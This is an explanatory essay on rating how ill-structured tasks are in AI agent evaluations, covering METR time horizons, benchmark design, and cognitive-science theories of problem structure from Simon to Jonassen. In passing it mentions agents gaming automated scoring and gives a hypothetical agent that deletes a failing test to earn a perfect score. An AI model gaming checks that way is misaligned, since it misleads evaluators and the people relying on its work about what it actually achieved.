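# Rating how ill-structured a task is when evaluating AI agents

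## What is an ill-structured task, and why would an evaluator rate it?

Cognitive scientists call a problem well structured if it gives the solver a starting point, a set of permitted moves, and a test that shows when the work is done. In an ill-structured problem, at least one of these is missing, vague, or disputed. SERC's *Well structured versus Ill structured problems* (2010), a guide for college teachers, takes its examples from the researchers Patricia King and Karen Kitchener. Solving an equation for x and converting a measurement from English to metric units are well-structured problems, while working out what really happened at the Hue massacre in Vietnam is an ill-structured one. A student can answer the equation with a number but must answer the question about Hue with a claim and an argument for it. The distinction is decades older than today's AI systems. Herbert Simon, one of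 the founders of AI research, made a definite and usable test of success the first requirement in his definition of a well-structured problem.

People who evaluate AI systems more often speak of messiness, a broader word for the features of real work that test tasks usually lack. Messiness includes poor structure, but it also covers opponents and irreversible mistakes. Chess, for example, is well structured because its rules and winning condition are completely explicit. It is still messy in two respects, because the player faces an opponent and can lose the game through a single blunder.

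### One software job in two versions

Suppose an online shop wants an AI system to work on its search page. In version A, the request describes a bug (searches containing an apostrophe return nothing) and comes with twelve automated tests, each of which runs a search and compares the result with the correct one. The job is finished when all twelve pass. In version B, the whole request is "users say the search page feels slow, make it better".

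The goal in version B is not entirely clear. The page may take a long time to load, or it may load quickly but stay blank for the first second, in which case a progress bar might end the complaints without making anything faster. Version B also doesn't define success. Cutting the wait from four seconds to two might or might not be enough, and the shop has not said whether it would accept slightly out-of-date results or a bigger server bill in exchange for speed.

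The solver of version B also lacks information, such as which users complained, on which phones, and at what time of day. This information may be in a support inbox that the AI system cannot open, or known only to the manager who wrote the request. There is also little feedback along the way. In version A, the solver can run the tests after each change and see the number that pass rise from nine to eleven. Timing the page in version B doesn't measure whether it *feels* slow, and the complaints may take weeks to stop.

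A task can ask for more speed, as version B does, and still be well structured. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which the solver tries to make a program for testing trading strategies thirty times faster while keeping all its functions intact. That is about as well structured as fixing the apostrophe bug. Another task in the paper's collection is to cut a script's running time as far as possible without changing what the script does. This task has a fixed measure (seconds) but no target, so it falls somewhere between the two versions of the search-page job. Because structure comes in degrees, a rating can record more about a task than a yes-or-no label can.

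### How evaluators test agents

An AI agent is an AI model combined with software that lets it act. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, calls this software a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model tools, such as a command line for running programs, and manages the loop in which the model takes a step, receives the result and takes another.

An agent evaluation gives an agent tasks and scores the results. In most of the tasks that Kwa and colleagues used, the agent receives instructions, from a sentence to a few paragraphs long, and starter resources such as code, data and documentation. It then works in an environment, typically a computer set up for the purpose, and a program scores the outcome between 0 and 1. METR runs each task six times, about a thousand runs in all, for *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements that it updates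 as new models appear. People then review any runs in which the agent may have gamed the scoring.

*Messier* (2026) rescored the same runs under different rules and found that requiring a pass on every check can hide partial progress and substantially change the reported results. Under such a rule, an agent that passes eleven of the twelve search-page tests gets the same zero as an agent that never started. The paper brings together 30 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) containing 11,891 tasks and 71,969 verifiers, the checks that decide whether some part of the work is right.

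Evaluators with a thousand runs to score have good reason to use a program, which costs little to run and can apply the same standard every time. But a program can only score tasks that resemble version A. Kwa and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own tasks, explaining that automatic scoring restricts the form a solution can take and so tends to remove open-endedness and the need for sensible value judgments.

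Some benchmark builders make the restriction a rule. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) advises builders to reject any task with subjective grading, such as "make this game more fun". It also offers a test of whether a task is well specified. Two experts read the description and each write a program to check solutions, and any solution that passes one program should pass the other. The apostrophe bug would probably pass this test. For the slow search page, one engineer might check the average loading time and another the number of complaints, and a solution could pass one check and fail the other. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), if the only proposed way to score a task is to ask a model whether the result looks correct, the builders send the task back and rework it until it yields something checkable. This keeps the task's subject matter but makes version B more like version A.

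These rules make sense for anyone who wants reliable scores, but they also exclude much ill-structured work, which probably biases the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It also reports that developers find the method harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. So the tasks that are easiest for evaluators to score are also the easiest for developers to train on.

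### Time horizons, and how clean the tasks are

The best-known summary of agent ability is METR's time horizon. To calculate it, METR pays skilled people to do each task and records how long the successful ones take. It then fits a curve relating each agent's chance of success to that human time. In the notation of Kwa and colleagues,

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot\beta\big)$$

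where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the agent's time horizon, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. When a task's length equals the agent's horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted chance of success is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a *person* two hours. The agent itself is usually several times faster. In May 2026 METR began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Its November update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks that would take people far longer, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially, as Newsroom America reported.

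METR warns against drawing conclusions about jobs from time horizons. On its measurements page, it calls its tasks "much 'cleaner' than real economically valuable labor". Most jobs, METR says, involve dealing with other people and have measures of success that no algorithm can score. METR also makes its tasks self-contained so that agents and outside contractors can attempt them fairly, whereas an employee draws on past conversations and familiarity with the code. In an essay, the research group Epoch AI makes a similar objection, that METR's tasks tend to be closed-ended and to need no extra context, while real tasks are bundled together and hard to separate.

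The difference shows up even in work that looks like version A. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The agents often wrote code that worked correctly but that the projects could not easily use as it was, because of thin test coverage, poor formatting or low general quality. In a later METR study, reported in The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four experienced developers reviewed 296 AI-written contributions and would have rejected about half of those that passed the automated tests. Many of the rejections were for functional errors, not just style. Tests can make a task look better structured than it is if they leave out standards held by the people who will use the work.

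"Clean" is still a vague word. METR warns readers to discount the time horizon when thinking about real work, but doesn't say by how much or for which kinds of work. To work that out, an evaluator has to rate how clean each task is.

### Structure, difficulty, complexity and length

A rating of structure is useful only if it measures something other than how hard, intricate or long a task is. These properties often occur together, and evaluators can easily mistake one for another.

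Difficulty is how likely a given solver is to fail, whatever the reason. Proving a stated theorem in Lean, a programming language whose software checks proofs step by step, is extremely well structured because the checker either accepts the proof or doesn't, yet almost everyone who tries it can fail. Naming a cat is ill structured and easy. *AutoSciBench* (2026), a system that generates scientific test questions, separates difficulty from structure. Three independent solvers attempt each question, and a judge model then decides whether the question and its data support a single answer. Only questions that pass this check receive a difficulty grade: easy if every solver succeeded, moderate if some did, and hard if none did. Without the check, a question with two defensible answers could look hard because the solvers picked the one its author did not have in mind.

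A task is more complex the more parts it has and the more those parts depend on each other. Timetabling two hundred trains is complex because moving one train disturbs many others, but a program can check any proposed timetable if the rules about platforms and crew hours are explicit. A one-line note of condolence to a customer has hardly any parts, but there is no agreed test of whether it succeeds.

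A task's length is also separate from how ill-structured it is. The task with the thirtyfold speed-up takes a skilled person about eight hours, but its target is explicit. Deciding whether a headline is fair might take a minute, and two editors might still disagree. Length also depends on who does the work. Kwa and colleagues report a bug in METR's code that took the code's maintainer 5 minutes to fix and an outside contractor 81 minutes.

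Length is also an uneven guide to difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks therefore adds much less difficulty for an AI system than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in length.

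Poor structure can itself make a task longer. Whoever takes on the slow search page has to find out what the shop wants before improving anything, and that takes time. An evaluator who compares only tasks of equal length will miss any effect that poor structure has through this extra time.

### Four uses of a rating

The most modest use is to describe a test suite. A success rate of 80% means little to someone who does not know what the tasks were like, and evaluators often report the tasks' subject and length but not their structure. METR has tried to fill this gap by counting up to 16 messiness factors per task. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) instead rates tasks drawn from people's jobs on eight scales, one of which runs from 1, for work that only rare experts can judge and on which they disagree, to 10, for work that a program can check completely. The apostrophe bug would score close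 to 10. The slow search page would score lower, though probably not at the bottom, because people can inspect and time the page.

A rating can also help an evaluator judge whether results carry over to real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble*, reported that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. On METR's curve, an agent with a 16-hour horizon should finish well over half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours. OpenAI found that its models do worse on real tasks set by its staff than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite, and Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret the gap. Poor structure may explain some of it, but the staff tasks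 may also differ in subject, required background knowledge and how their length was estimated. If someone rated both sets for structure, an evaluator could compare the well-structured staff tasks with METR's and see how much of the gap remained.

The same reasoning applies within a single suite, where agents succeed at some tasks and fail at others of equal length. METR gives the example of an agent built on GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Length cannot explain this split, but structure might explain some of it. Kwa and colleagues read 63 failed runs by two older models and noticed that agents seemed to struggle where feedback was unclear or where they had to seek out relevant information. This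 was an impression from reading transcripts, and rating each task's structure would allow a proper test.

Ratings can also be evidence that ill-structuredness doesn't explain why agents do worse on some tasks. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks. Yet a request like "change this setting" is fairly clear. If the screen tasks were rated as well structured, an evaluator would look for another cause, perhaps how well the models read a screen.

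Ratings can also guide the choice of which tasks to build next. *Messier* suggests using its labels for occupation, subject, available actions and difficulty to build targeted evaluations, and a label for structure could be used the same way. An evaluator might discover that a suite has plenty of long tasks with explicit targets and almost none that are short and vague. Filling such a gap is expensive because people usually have to do the scoring. METR's November 2026 update included a task of this kind, in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers judged them. The staff did not consider any of the designs useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Such expert judging is scarce, and rating the tasks already in a suite would help an evaluator decide where to use it.

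## What did cognitive scientists mean by an ill-structured problem?

The researchers who introduced the idea of an ill-structured problem did not fully agree on what structure is, and an evaluator who wants to rate it has to define it. Three of these researchers were colleagues at the Carnegie Institute of Technology around 1960. Walter Reitman focused on how much of a problem the solver has to fill in, Allen Newell on which methods the solver can use, and Herbert Simon on a list of requirements that a problem may meet or fail. Their definitions often cover the same problems, but where they differ, the choice of definition changes what a rating measures.

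### Reitman's fugue and Newell's weak methods

Reitman and his co-investigator Marta Sánchez taped an unnamed composer thinking aloud while writing a fugue at the piano, according to *On fugues and functionalism* (2020), a talk on the history of this research. Reitman searched the 150-page transcript for ideas for Argus, a computer model of thinking. He meant Argus to complement the General Problem Solver, a program Newell and Simon had recently built with the programmer Cliff Shaw.

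Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, quotes Reitman's remark that problems like composing a fugue come with few constraints, even though most people would call them complex. By a constraint Reitman meant anything that helps to define the problem. The composer's main constraint was that the finished piece should be a fugue, which Reitman called an open constraint because it is incompletely specified. The composer generates the other constraints along the way. The fugue becomes an exposition, a development and a conclusion, the exposition becomes thematic material and countermaterial, and so on down.

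The phrase "make it better" in the request about the slow search page is an open constraint in this sense. Reitman also sorted problems by whether information is missing from the starting point, the goal or the permitted steps. *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces* (Goel, 1992) applies this to writing a novel, where the starting point is incompletely specified, the goal even less so, and the steps not at all. On this view, a rating could record which of these parts of a task are open as well as how open the task is.

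Simon reports that Newell defined ill-structured problems quite differently, as those for which only weak methods are available. A weak method applies to a wide range of problems but solves them inefficiently. The most basic is generate and test, in which the solver produces a candidate answer, checks it, and tries another if it fails. Bennett and Dietterich, in *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*, explain that Newell hoped to describe every problem-solving method in AI as an improvement on generate and test, and so to clarify how a method's generality relates to its power.

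Bennett and Dietterich give the example of a well-designed combination safe, where a person supplies combinations and the safe tests them. Suppose the person learns that the owner always uses a birthday. By trying only dates, they will probably open the door much sooner, but this procedure won't work on most other safes. Bennett and Dietterich call this kind of change "test incorporation" because knowledge about which answers are correct moves into the step that produces candidates.

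The safe also shows how Newell's definition differs from the usual one. The problem has a definite test, since the door either opens or stays shut. But trial and error is the only method available, so by Newell's definition the problem is ill structured. It would stop being ill structured if someone discovered a quick way to work out the combination. This makes it hard for an evaluator to separate structure from difficulty, because the lack of an efficient method is one of the main reasons solvers fail. It's also hard to diagnose poor structure by watching for weak methods, because Laird and Newell (1983), in *A Universal Weak Method*, found them throughout AI systems and suggested that they may be the basic methods of all intelligent systems.

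### Simon's six requirements

Simon pointed out that people define ill-structured problems as those that are not well structured. He compared the term to "UFO", which covers any aerial phenomenon that known laws and objects don't explain. Nobody can prove that such a leftover category is empty, and its members may have little in common. So two tasks rated equally low for structure may be ill-structured for unrelated reasons.

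He thought a formal definition of a well-structured problem was impossible, so he collected requirements that people had proposed at one time or another. A problem is well structured to the extent that it meets some or all of them. Several refer to a problem space, meaning the situations (or states) that a solver can represent while working on the problem, together with the moves that lead from one state to another. In slightly plainer words than Simon's, the requirements are:

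1. There is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical way of applying it. The twelve automated tests for the apostrophe bug are an example.
2. At least one problem space can represent the starting state, the goal and every state that the solver may reach or consider on the way.
3. A problem space can also represent the legal moves, along with any other moves that the solver might consider.
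4. Any knowledge that the solver can acquire about the problem fits into one or more problem spaces.
5. If the solver has to act on the outside world, its representation of what each action does is completely accurate.
6. All of this holds in practice. The basic steps need only a practicable amount of computation, and the solver can find the information it needs with a practicable amount of search.

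What is practicable depends on the solver's computing power and, Simon adds, its patience. But the last requirement applies only to the *basic steps*, and finding the solution may still take far too long. Trying one combination on the safe takes seconds, even if trying them all would take years. Simon therefore counts the safe as well structured, and a problem can meet all six requirements while remaining hopelessly difficult. For someone rating tasks, this is a big advantage over Newell's definition.

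### Theorem proving and chess

Simon concludes that finding a proof in formal logic is an ill-structured problem for some solvers, if his requirement about knowledge is read literally. The task seems well structured because a program can check every step and there is no outside world to represent, but the axioms and rules of inference don't define everything a solver may want to think about. A logician might work backwards from the formula they hope to prove, through formulas that nobody has proved yet, although these are not legal steps in a proof. They might also borrow an idea from the proof of a similar theorem, or reason about the logical system from outside it. If a well-structured problem has to define all such resources in advance, then proving a theorem that requires a new idea is an ill-structured problem.

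An evaluator can reasonably disagree with this conclusion, because it would make almost any problem where ingenuity helps ill structured, and so confuse structure with difficulty again. SERC's definition has a similar problem. It defines a well-structured problem as one that yields a right answer when the solver applies an appropriate algorithm, but for many theorems nobody knows an algorithm that would find a proof in reasonable time. Evaluators can avoid this confusion by asking separately whether the task has a definite test and whether the solver is likely to know how to pass it.

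Chess raises two further difficulties. "Best move" has an exact meaning in principle, but the number of possible continuations is so large that in most positions nobody can work out which move it is. A program instead looks for the move that scores highest on an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good a position is. Finding that move is a well-structured problem, but it isn't the same as winning the game. The player also can't take back a move, and the opponent often replies unexpectedly, so the player has to keep redefining the problem. In Simon's view, chess is well structured "in the small", while the player considers a single move, and ill structured "in the large", over a whole game.

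When Simon was writing, the best chess programs played only moderately well. Today's programs beat every human player, but his argument holds because they still choose moves by estimating.

A player choosing the twentieth move cannot yet use the perfect test available to someone scoring the finished game. An agent can be in the same position. If the shop ran its twelve search tests only after the agent had handed in its work, the evaluator would have a mechanical test that the agent could not use while working. So a rater who records that a task has a definite test should also record who can use it, and when.

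### Designing a house

Simon's main example of an ill-structured problem is an architect designing a house. He assumes that the architect wants to be creative and won't use a standard design. The architect starts without a definite criterion for a good design. No one could list all the structures and materials the architect might consider, which Simon says include geodesic domes, ice and camel hides. The architect's drawings and models also predict the finished building imperfectly. Simon notes that Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, which Wright presumably didn't intend. Some of the relevant information only turns up late in the work, almost by accident.

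The client says how many rooms the family needs and names a budget, which the architect multiplies by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it as a constraint. Further conversation helps but leaves the goals quite incomplete. The architect then breaks the house into a floor plan and a structure, the structure into support, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and electrical systems. Thinking about each part reminds the architect of its requirements, such as that the heating should keep the house at 70 degrees when it is 5 below zero outside. Designing the heating is now a fairly well-structured problem, even though it began as part of the ill-structured problem of designing the house.

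To explain this, Simon proposes a system with two parts. A problem solver works on the current small, well-structured problem. Meanwhile, a mechanism for "noticing and evoking" recognises familiar features in the work and retrieves new goals, constraints and alternatives from memory, which slightly change the problem to be solved.

An architect who works piece by piece may neglect the connections between parts, or undo an earlier solution after forgetting the reasons for it. The finished house may then violate requirements that the design met earlier. The order of work also matters, since an architect who starts with the facade will produce a different kind of house from one who starts with the rooms.

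Organisations divide up work in the same way. Simon quotes a description from the 1920s of how the British navy designed a battleship, in which about fourteen departments helped to settle the final details. Each group of experts seems to have had a fairly well-structured job, but the process as a whole met none of the six requirements. Similarly, tasks that benchmark builders take from a large project will probably look much better structured than the project did, because somebody has already decided how to divide the work.

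### A boundary that moves with the solver

Simon drew three conclusions that affect how to rate structure. One is that there is no sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. An evaluator can still choose a cut-off for convenience, but shouldn't expect agents' behaviour to change abruptly there.

Simon also concluded that structure depends on the solver. A solver that can attend to only a little information at a time, but draws on a very large memory, will keep discovering that something it hadn't considered is relevant, so almost any problem will appear ill structured to it. Simon suggested that the size of the relevant body of knowledge might be the only thing that separates ill-structured problems from well-structured ones, but that seems too strong. The shop didn't say whether it would accept slightly out-of-date search results, and its request would still have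 that gap if very little knowledge were relevant to it.

The weaker claim, that structure depends partly on the solver, is hard to deny. An architect who already has a suitable design faces a much better-structured problem than one who doesn't. Likewise, an agent that can open the shop's support inbox faces a much better-structured problem than one that can't. Raters therefore have to specify the solver, including its tools, documents and background knowledge.

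This creates a difficulty for anyone comparing AI models. If the rater counts a task as well structured because a strong model handles it easily, the rating can't help explain why the model succeeds. The ratings would also change with every new model. It is probably better to rate every task for the same reference solver, such as a competent professional from outside the company who has only the materials supplied with the task. Differences between models would then affect their success rates but not the ratings.

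Even with a fixed reference solver, a task can change category over time. The architect's problem becomes better structured as the work goes on, and version B of the search-page job becomes much more like version A once the manager agrees to a two-second target. The rater therefore has to choose the point at which to rate the task, and the obvious choice is when the solver receives it.

Simon's last conclusion was that the world presents people with ill-structured problems, which become well structured only while someone is preparing them for a solver. With slight exaggeration, he wrote that there are no well-structured problems, "only ISPs that have been formalized for problem solvers" (ISP is his abbreviation for ill-structured problem). The General Problem Solver clearly needed this preparation. *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), an account of Newell's career by his collaborators John Laird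 and Paul Rosenbloom, gives the example of someone in Pittsburgh who wants to reach an office in Menlo Park, California. The program looks for the most important difference between the current situation and the goal, here a distance of more than 2,000 miles, and picks an action that reduces it, such as taking a flight. If the traveller has no ticket, getting one becomes a new problem. But a programmer had to specify beforehand that tickets and locations matter, and which actions the program could take. Laird and Rosenbloom regard knowing what to include and what to ignore as a key insight in solving any problem.

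Some people took this to mean that the real problem solving is over once someone has formulated the problem. Simon and Newell replied that, if that were true, only the first of several similar tasks would give a person any trouble, because the same formulation would serve for the rest. But Simon accepted that much of the effort goes into structuring a problem and only a fraction into solving it.

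Benchmark builders now do much of the structuring work that the General Problem Solver's programmers did. *Agents' Last Exam* reworks tasks until a program can check the answers, which does some of the structuring for the agent. A rating of the finished task won't show how much structure was added. An evaluator who cares about real work could also rate the original job and use the difference as a rough measure of the help the agent received.

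### Designers compared with puzzle solvers

Simon expected that AI systems could handle ill-structured problems without any fundamentally new mechanism. If he was right, people should work on ill-structured and well-structured problems in much the same way. Goel tested this by comparing designers with people solving an arithmetic puzzle.

The puzzle was DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. Each letter stands for a digit, D is 5, and the solver has to find the other digits that make the sum correct. Goel compared two undergraduates' recorded attempts, taken from Newell and Simon's 1972 book *Human Problem Solving*, with new recordings of three professionals: an architect designing an automated post office for the Berkeley campus, a mechanical engineer designing a machine for the post office, and an instructional designer planning a course on a piece of software. He examined sixteen recordings but reported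 detailed results for these five. The designers thought aloud as they worked for two to three hours, and the experimenter played the client, answering questions but never starting a conversation. Goel divided the designers' transcripts into statements that lasted about eight seconds on average, and coded each one for what the person was doing and where the knowledge came from. He then recoded the puzzle transcripts with a modified version of the same scheme.

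The largest difference was in explicit deductive inference, which produced 41% of the statements in the puzzle transcripts but only 1.3% in the design transcripts. The designers mostly seemed to recall earlier ideas and modify them, or to draw conclusions that did not strictly follow. They decided for themselves when the work was good enough, relying on experience, professional standards and what they thought the client expected. They also developed early ideas gradually and seldom threw them away. In the puzzle, most approaches were wrong, and a solver who abandoned one had to start again on another.

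Goel also counted the connections people made between parts of a problem. The architect divided the post office into 34 parts and made about 83 of the 1,122 possible connections between them (7.4%). One of the puzzle solvers had six parts, the columns of the sum, and made six of the 30 possible connections (20%). The ill-structured problem had more parts but the well-structured one was more tightly connected, so neither was simply more complex than the other.

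Goel attributes many of these differences to the kinds of constraint each problem has. The rules of a puzzle or game define the task, so someone who moves a rook diagonally is no longer playing chess. Many constraints on a design are negotiable. An architect who persuades a client to renovate the old house instead of building a new one is still doing the job. The designers Goel studied tried to change the client's expectations to suit solutions they already knew, which the puzzle solvers could not do.

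The distinction applies well to AI agents. An agent that deletes one of the twelve search tests in version A to get a perfect score has cheated. In version B, an agent that asks whether it can work only on the phone version of the page may be doing what a good engineer would do. A rater could therefore ask which parts of a task the solver may renegotiate.

Goel's numbers are weak evidence because he reported on five people, and the two groups differed in far more than the structure of their problems. The designers were professionals and the puzzle solvers were students, the designers could talk to a client, and doing a sum naturally takes more deduction than designing a building. Design tasks also typically take days to months, whereas these puzzles take minutes to hours. Goel deliberately chose a typical case of each kind to make the differences stand out, so his results offer little evidence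 about problems in between. They also don't show that the two kinds of problem call on different abilities, because nobody attempted both. To test that, a researcher would need to give the same people a well-structured and an ill-structured task in the same subject, and see whether those who did well on one also did well on the other.

Simon's defenders can also point out that, by Goel's own account, the designers and the puzzle solvers were hard to tell apart at the level of individual states and the operations that change them, which is how researchers usually describe a problem space. The differences appeared only when he looked at longer stretches of work. Simon claimed that the same basic processes could produce both a house design and a puzzle solution. That claim allows for differences between the two activities, so Goel's results are compatible with it. An evaluator doesn't need to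 settle this dispute, because even if the underlying processes are the same, an agent might organise them well on one kind of task and badly on the other.

### Does the problem exist before the designer?

A more radical objection is that there may be no fixed problem to rate. Around the time of Simon's paper, the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described problems they called "wicked", in contrast to "tame" ones. Goel takes from them the idea that design problems have better and worse answers but no right or wrong ones. Such problems can't have an answer key, but graders can still judge which of two pieces of work is better.

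In *Exploring the Structure of Design Problems* (2003), the design researcher Kees Dorst notes that many writers on design think its problems fail Simon's first two requirements, a definite test and a problem space that can represent every relevant state. Simon himself said the same about the architect's house. Dorst's main objection is that Simon left the noticing and evoking mechanism unspecified. He also quotes the philosopher Donald Schön's criticism that Simon's science applies only to "well-formed problems already extracted from situations of practice". Schön thought that designers set the task and sketch possible solutions in a single act, which he called framing.

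In *The Problem of Design Problems*, Dorst concludes that "the design problem" does not exist as an objective entity. The designer discovers part of it and has to make the rest. He bases this partly on research with Nigel Cross, in which they observed that creative designers revise the problem and the solution together until the two fit, at least temporarily.

Dorst distinguishes three elements in most design problems, and the slow search page has all of them. Some requirements are fixed, such as the need for searches to still return the right results. Much of the problem becomes clear only in response to proposals. The shop's manager may not know whether a progress bar would be acceptable until somebody suggests one. The rest, such as what the progress bar should look like, is largely up to the designer, who also sets the standards for judging it. A rater could assess the fixed requirements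 by reading the request, but assessing the other two elements would require predicting how the conversation with the manager might go.

Simon's defenders have a good answer to part of this criticism. He already held that the problem changes throughout the work, that its structure depends on the solver, and that the order in which an architect works affects the result. He also partly specified his mechanism, describing it as a set of rules, each of which retrieves relevant information when a particular feature of the situation is present. He sketched how such rules would generate possible moves in chess, but admitted that researchers had little experience building such a system with a very large memory.

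They have more trouble with the standards that the designer or client has to supply. Simon's architect can look up the right temperature for a house, but an agent can't learn from stored knowledge whether this shop would accept search results that are a minute out of date, because the shop has to decide that. A rater should therefore distinguish missing standards that the solver could look up from those that somebody still has to choose.

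Dorst also points to the failure of the older kind of AI, which represented the relevant parts of the world and applied formal procedures to them. Simon seems to have been right that machines could work on ill-structured problems, but probably wrong that the methods of 1973 needed only extending. Today's agents take on requests like version B, and they draw on an enormous store of knowledge, which he had identified as the main thing missing from the programs of his day. But that knowledge comes mostly from training on large amounts of data, not from the kind of rules and search procedures he had in mind.

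Dorst's most useful suggestion for evaluators is a five-level scale of expertise, which he borrows from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. A novice follows strict rules, a competent problem solver picks out what is relevant and makes a plan, and an expert sees what to do and does it without a separate stage of reasoning. The same designer can be an expert on one part of a project and a novice on another. Dorst calls his own version of the model primitive and says it still needs testing.

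If he is right, expertise will affect raters as well as solvers. An experienced engineer who reads that a search page feels slow may think of three likely causes and rate the task as fairly well structured, while a newcomer may not know where to start and rate it as much less structured. Each rating could be right for a solver with the same experience as the rater, so the instructions need to specify whose view raters should take.

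## On which separate dimensions can a task lack structure?

A task can meet some of Simon's requirements and fail others, so an evaluator who records only that it is ill structured leaves out which ones it fails. Researchers have tried to keep that information by sorting problems into finer types or rating each problem on several scales.

### Jonassen's eleven types

David Jonassen, who studied how to teach problem solving, began with two categories. In 1997 he proposed one method of instruction for well-structured problems and another for ill-structured ones. In *Toward a design theory of problem solving* (2000), he expanded the two categories into eleven types. He collected hundreds of problems to find them, according to a summary on Pressbooks. EduTechWiki's *Problem solving* lists the types in his order, which runs roughly from the most structured to the least:

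1. Logical problems, such as getting a fox, a goose and a sack of grain across a river.
2. Algorithmic problems, such as long division.
3. Story problems, where the solver has to pick the right formula from a description.
4. Rule-using problems, such as finding a book through a library catalogue.
5. Decision-making problems, such as choosing between insurance policies.
6. Troubleshooting, such as finding the cause of the apostrophe bug.
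7. Diagnosis-solution problems, where a doctor, for example, finds the fault, chooses a treatment and monitors it.
8. Strategic performance, where the solver applies tactics in real time, as a pilot does.
9. Case analysis, where the solver identifies possible solutions and argues for one.
10. Design problems, where the solver has to structure the problem as well as produce something.
11. Dilemmas, where the solver weighs considerations that may be impossible to reconcile.

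The descriptions of the last five types draw on Jonassen's own table, which Funke, in *Komplexes Problemlösen*, reproduces in German.

The order works as a first sort, but it ranks problems on a single scale even when they lack structure in different ways. A pilot landing in gusty wind knows what counts as success, and the landing is hard because conditions change by the second. A hospital committee choosing which of two patients receives a kidney may have complete medical records but no agreed standard for choosing. The order ranks the committee's dilemma as less structured than the landing, even though the committee has more stable conditions and fewer permitted actions.

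Jonassen also separated structure from complexity and abstractness. He pointed out that a video game can be complex and well structured, while choosing what to wear is usually simple and ill structured. Abstractness is how little a problem depends on a particular subject or situation. The river puzzle is very abstract because any three items that obeyed the same rules would make the same puzzle. The apostrophe bug is just as well structured but depends on how one shop wrote its code. A rater who overlooks the difference between structure and abstractness might call a tax calculation ill structured when the solver just doesn't know the tax rules.

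*All Problems Are Not Equal* (Jonassen and Woei Hung, 2008) divides problem difficulty into complexity and structure. Complexity covers the breadth of knowledge required, how advanced that knowledge is, how intricate the solution procedure is, and how many relationships the solver has to consider at once. Structure covers how much of the problem is hidden, how many ways people can interpret it, how many disciplines it involves, how much it changes, and how many competing solutions are legitimate.

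Four of the five items under structure could go into a rating form almost unchanged. The fifth, the number of disciplines, seems closer to complexity. Building a bridge may require geologists, engineers and accountants even when the contract states the span, the load and the price.

### Counting the parts of a task

Other researchers have tried to measure complexity directly, but they don't agree on what it is. *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity* (Chen, Paas and Sweller, 2023) reproduces a list of 24 definitions that two other researchers compiled in 2012. Many count something, such as elements, acts or goals, but the list also includes ambiguity and uncertainty, which have more to do with structure. An evaluator who borrows a complexity scale may therefore be partly measuring structure by accident.

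Robert Wood's 1986 model, the best known of the counting methods, describes a task by its products, acts and information cues. As *Cyber-Human System for Remote Collaborators* (2020) summarises his definitions, products are what the behaviour creates, an act is a pattern of behaviour with an identifiable purpose, and a cue is a piece of information someone can base a judgment on. Wood distinguished three kinds of complexity. Component complexity counts the acts and cues, coordinative complexity counts the dependencies between acts, and dynamic complexity measures how much these change over time.

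Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, used the first two kinds and gave dependencies twice the weight of cues:

$$TC = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i + 2\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i$$

Here $TC$ is the task's complexity, $n$ is the number of acts, $c_i$ is the number of distinct cues needed for act $i$, and $r_i$ is the number of earlier acts it directly depends on.

Suppose a programmer fixes the apostrophe bug in four acts. Reproducing the fault uses two cues (the search term and the empty result), and finding the faulty line uses three (the error log and two files of code). Rewriting the line uses two (the line itself and the database's rule for apostrophes), and running the tests uses one (the number that pass), for a total of eight cues. Each act after the first depends on the one before, so there are three dependencies. Each counts double, which brings the total to 8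 + 2 × 3 = 14.

The total depends on how finely the rater divides the work. If the rater counts reading the log and reading the code as separate acts, the number of cues stays the same, but there is one more dependency and the total rises to 16. The rater can't count the acts for the slow search page, because it's unclear from the request which fix the shop wants. Adding a progress bar might take four acts and rebuilding the database forty. Wood's formula therefore works only for tasks that already have a fair amount of structure, because someone has to know what the acts are.

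Scores from Wood's scheme can look odd when read as ratings of structure. A 2022 meta-analysis, *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, gave each experimental task 0 or 1 on each of Wood's three kinds of complexity. A forecasting tournament scored the maximum of three, although forecasts can eventually be checked against events. Generating ideas for a new product scored zero, although there is usually no definite test of a good idea. Both scores may be fair ratings of complexity, but they are poor guides to structure.

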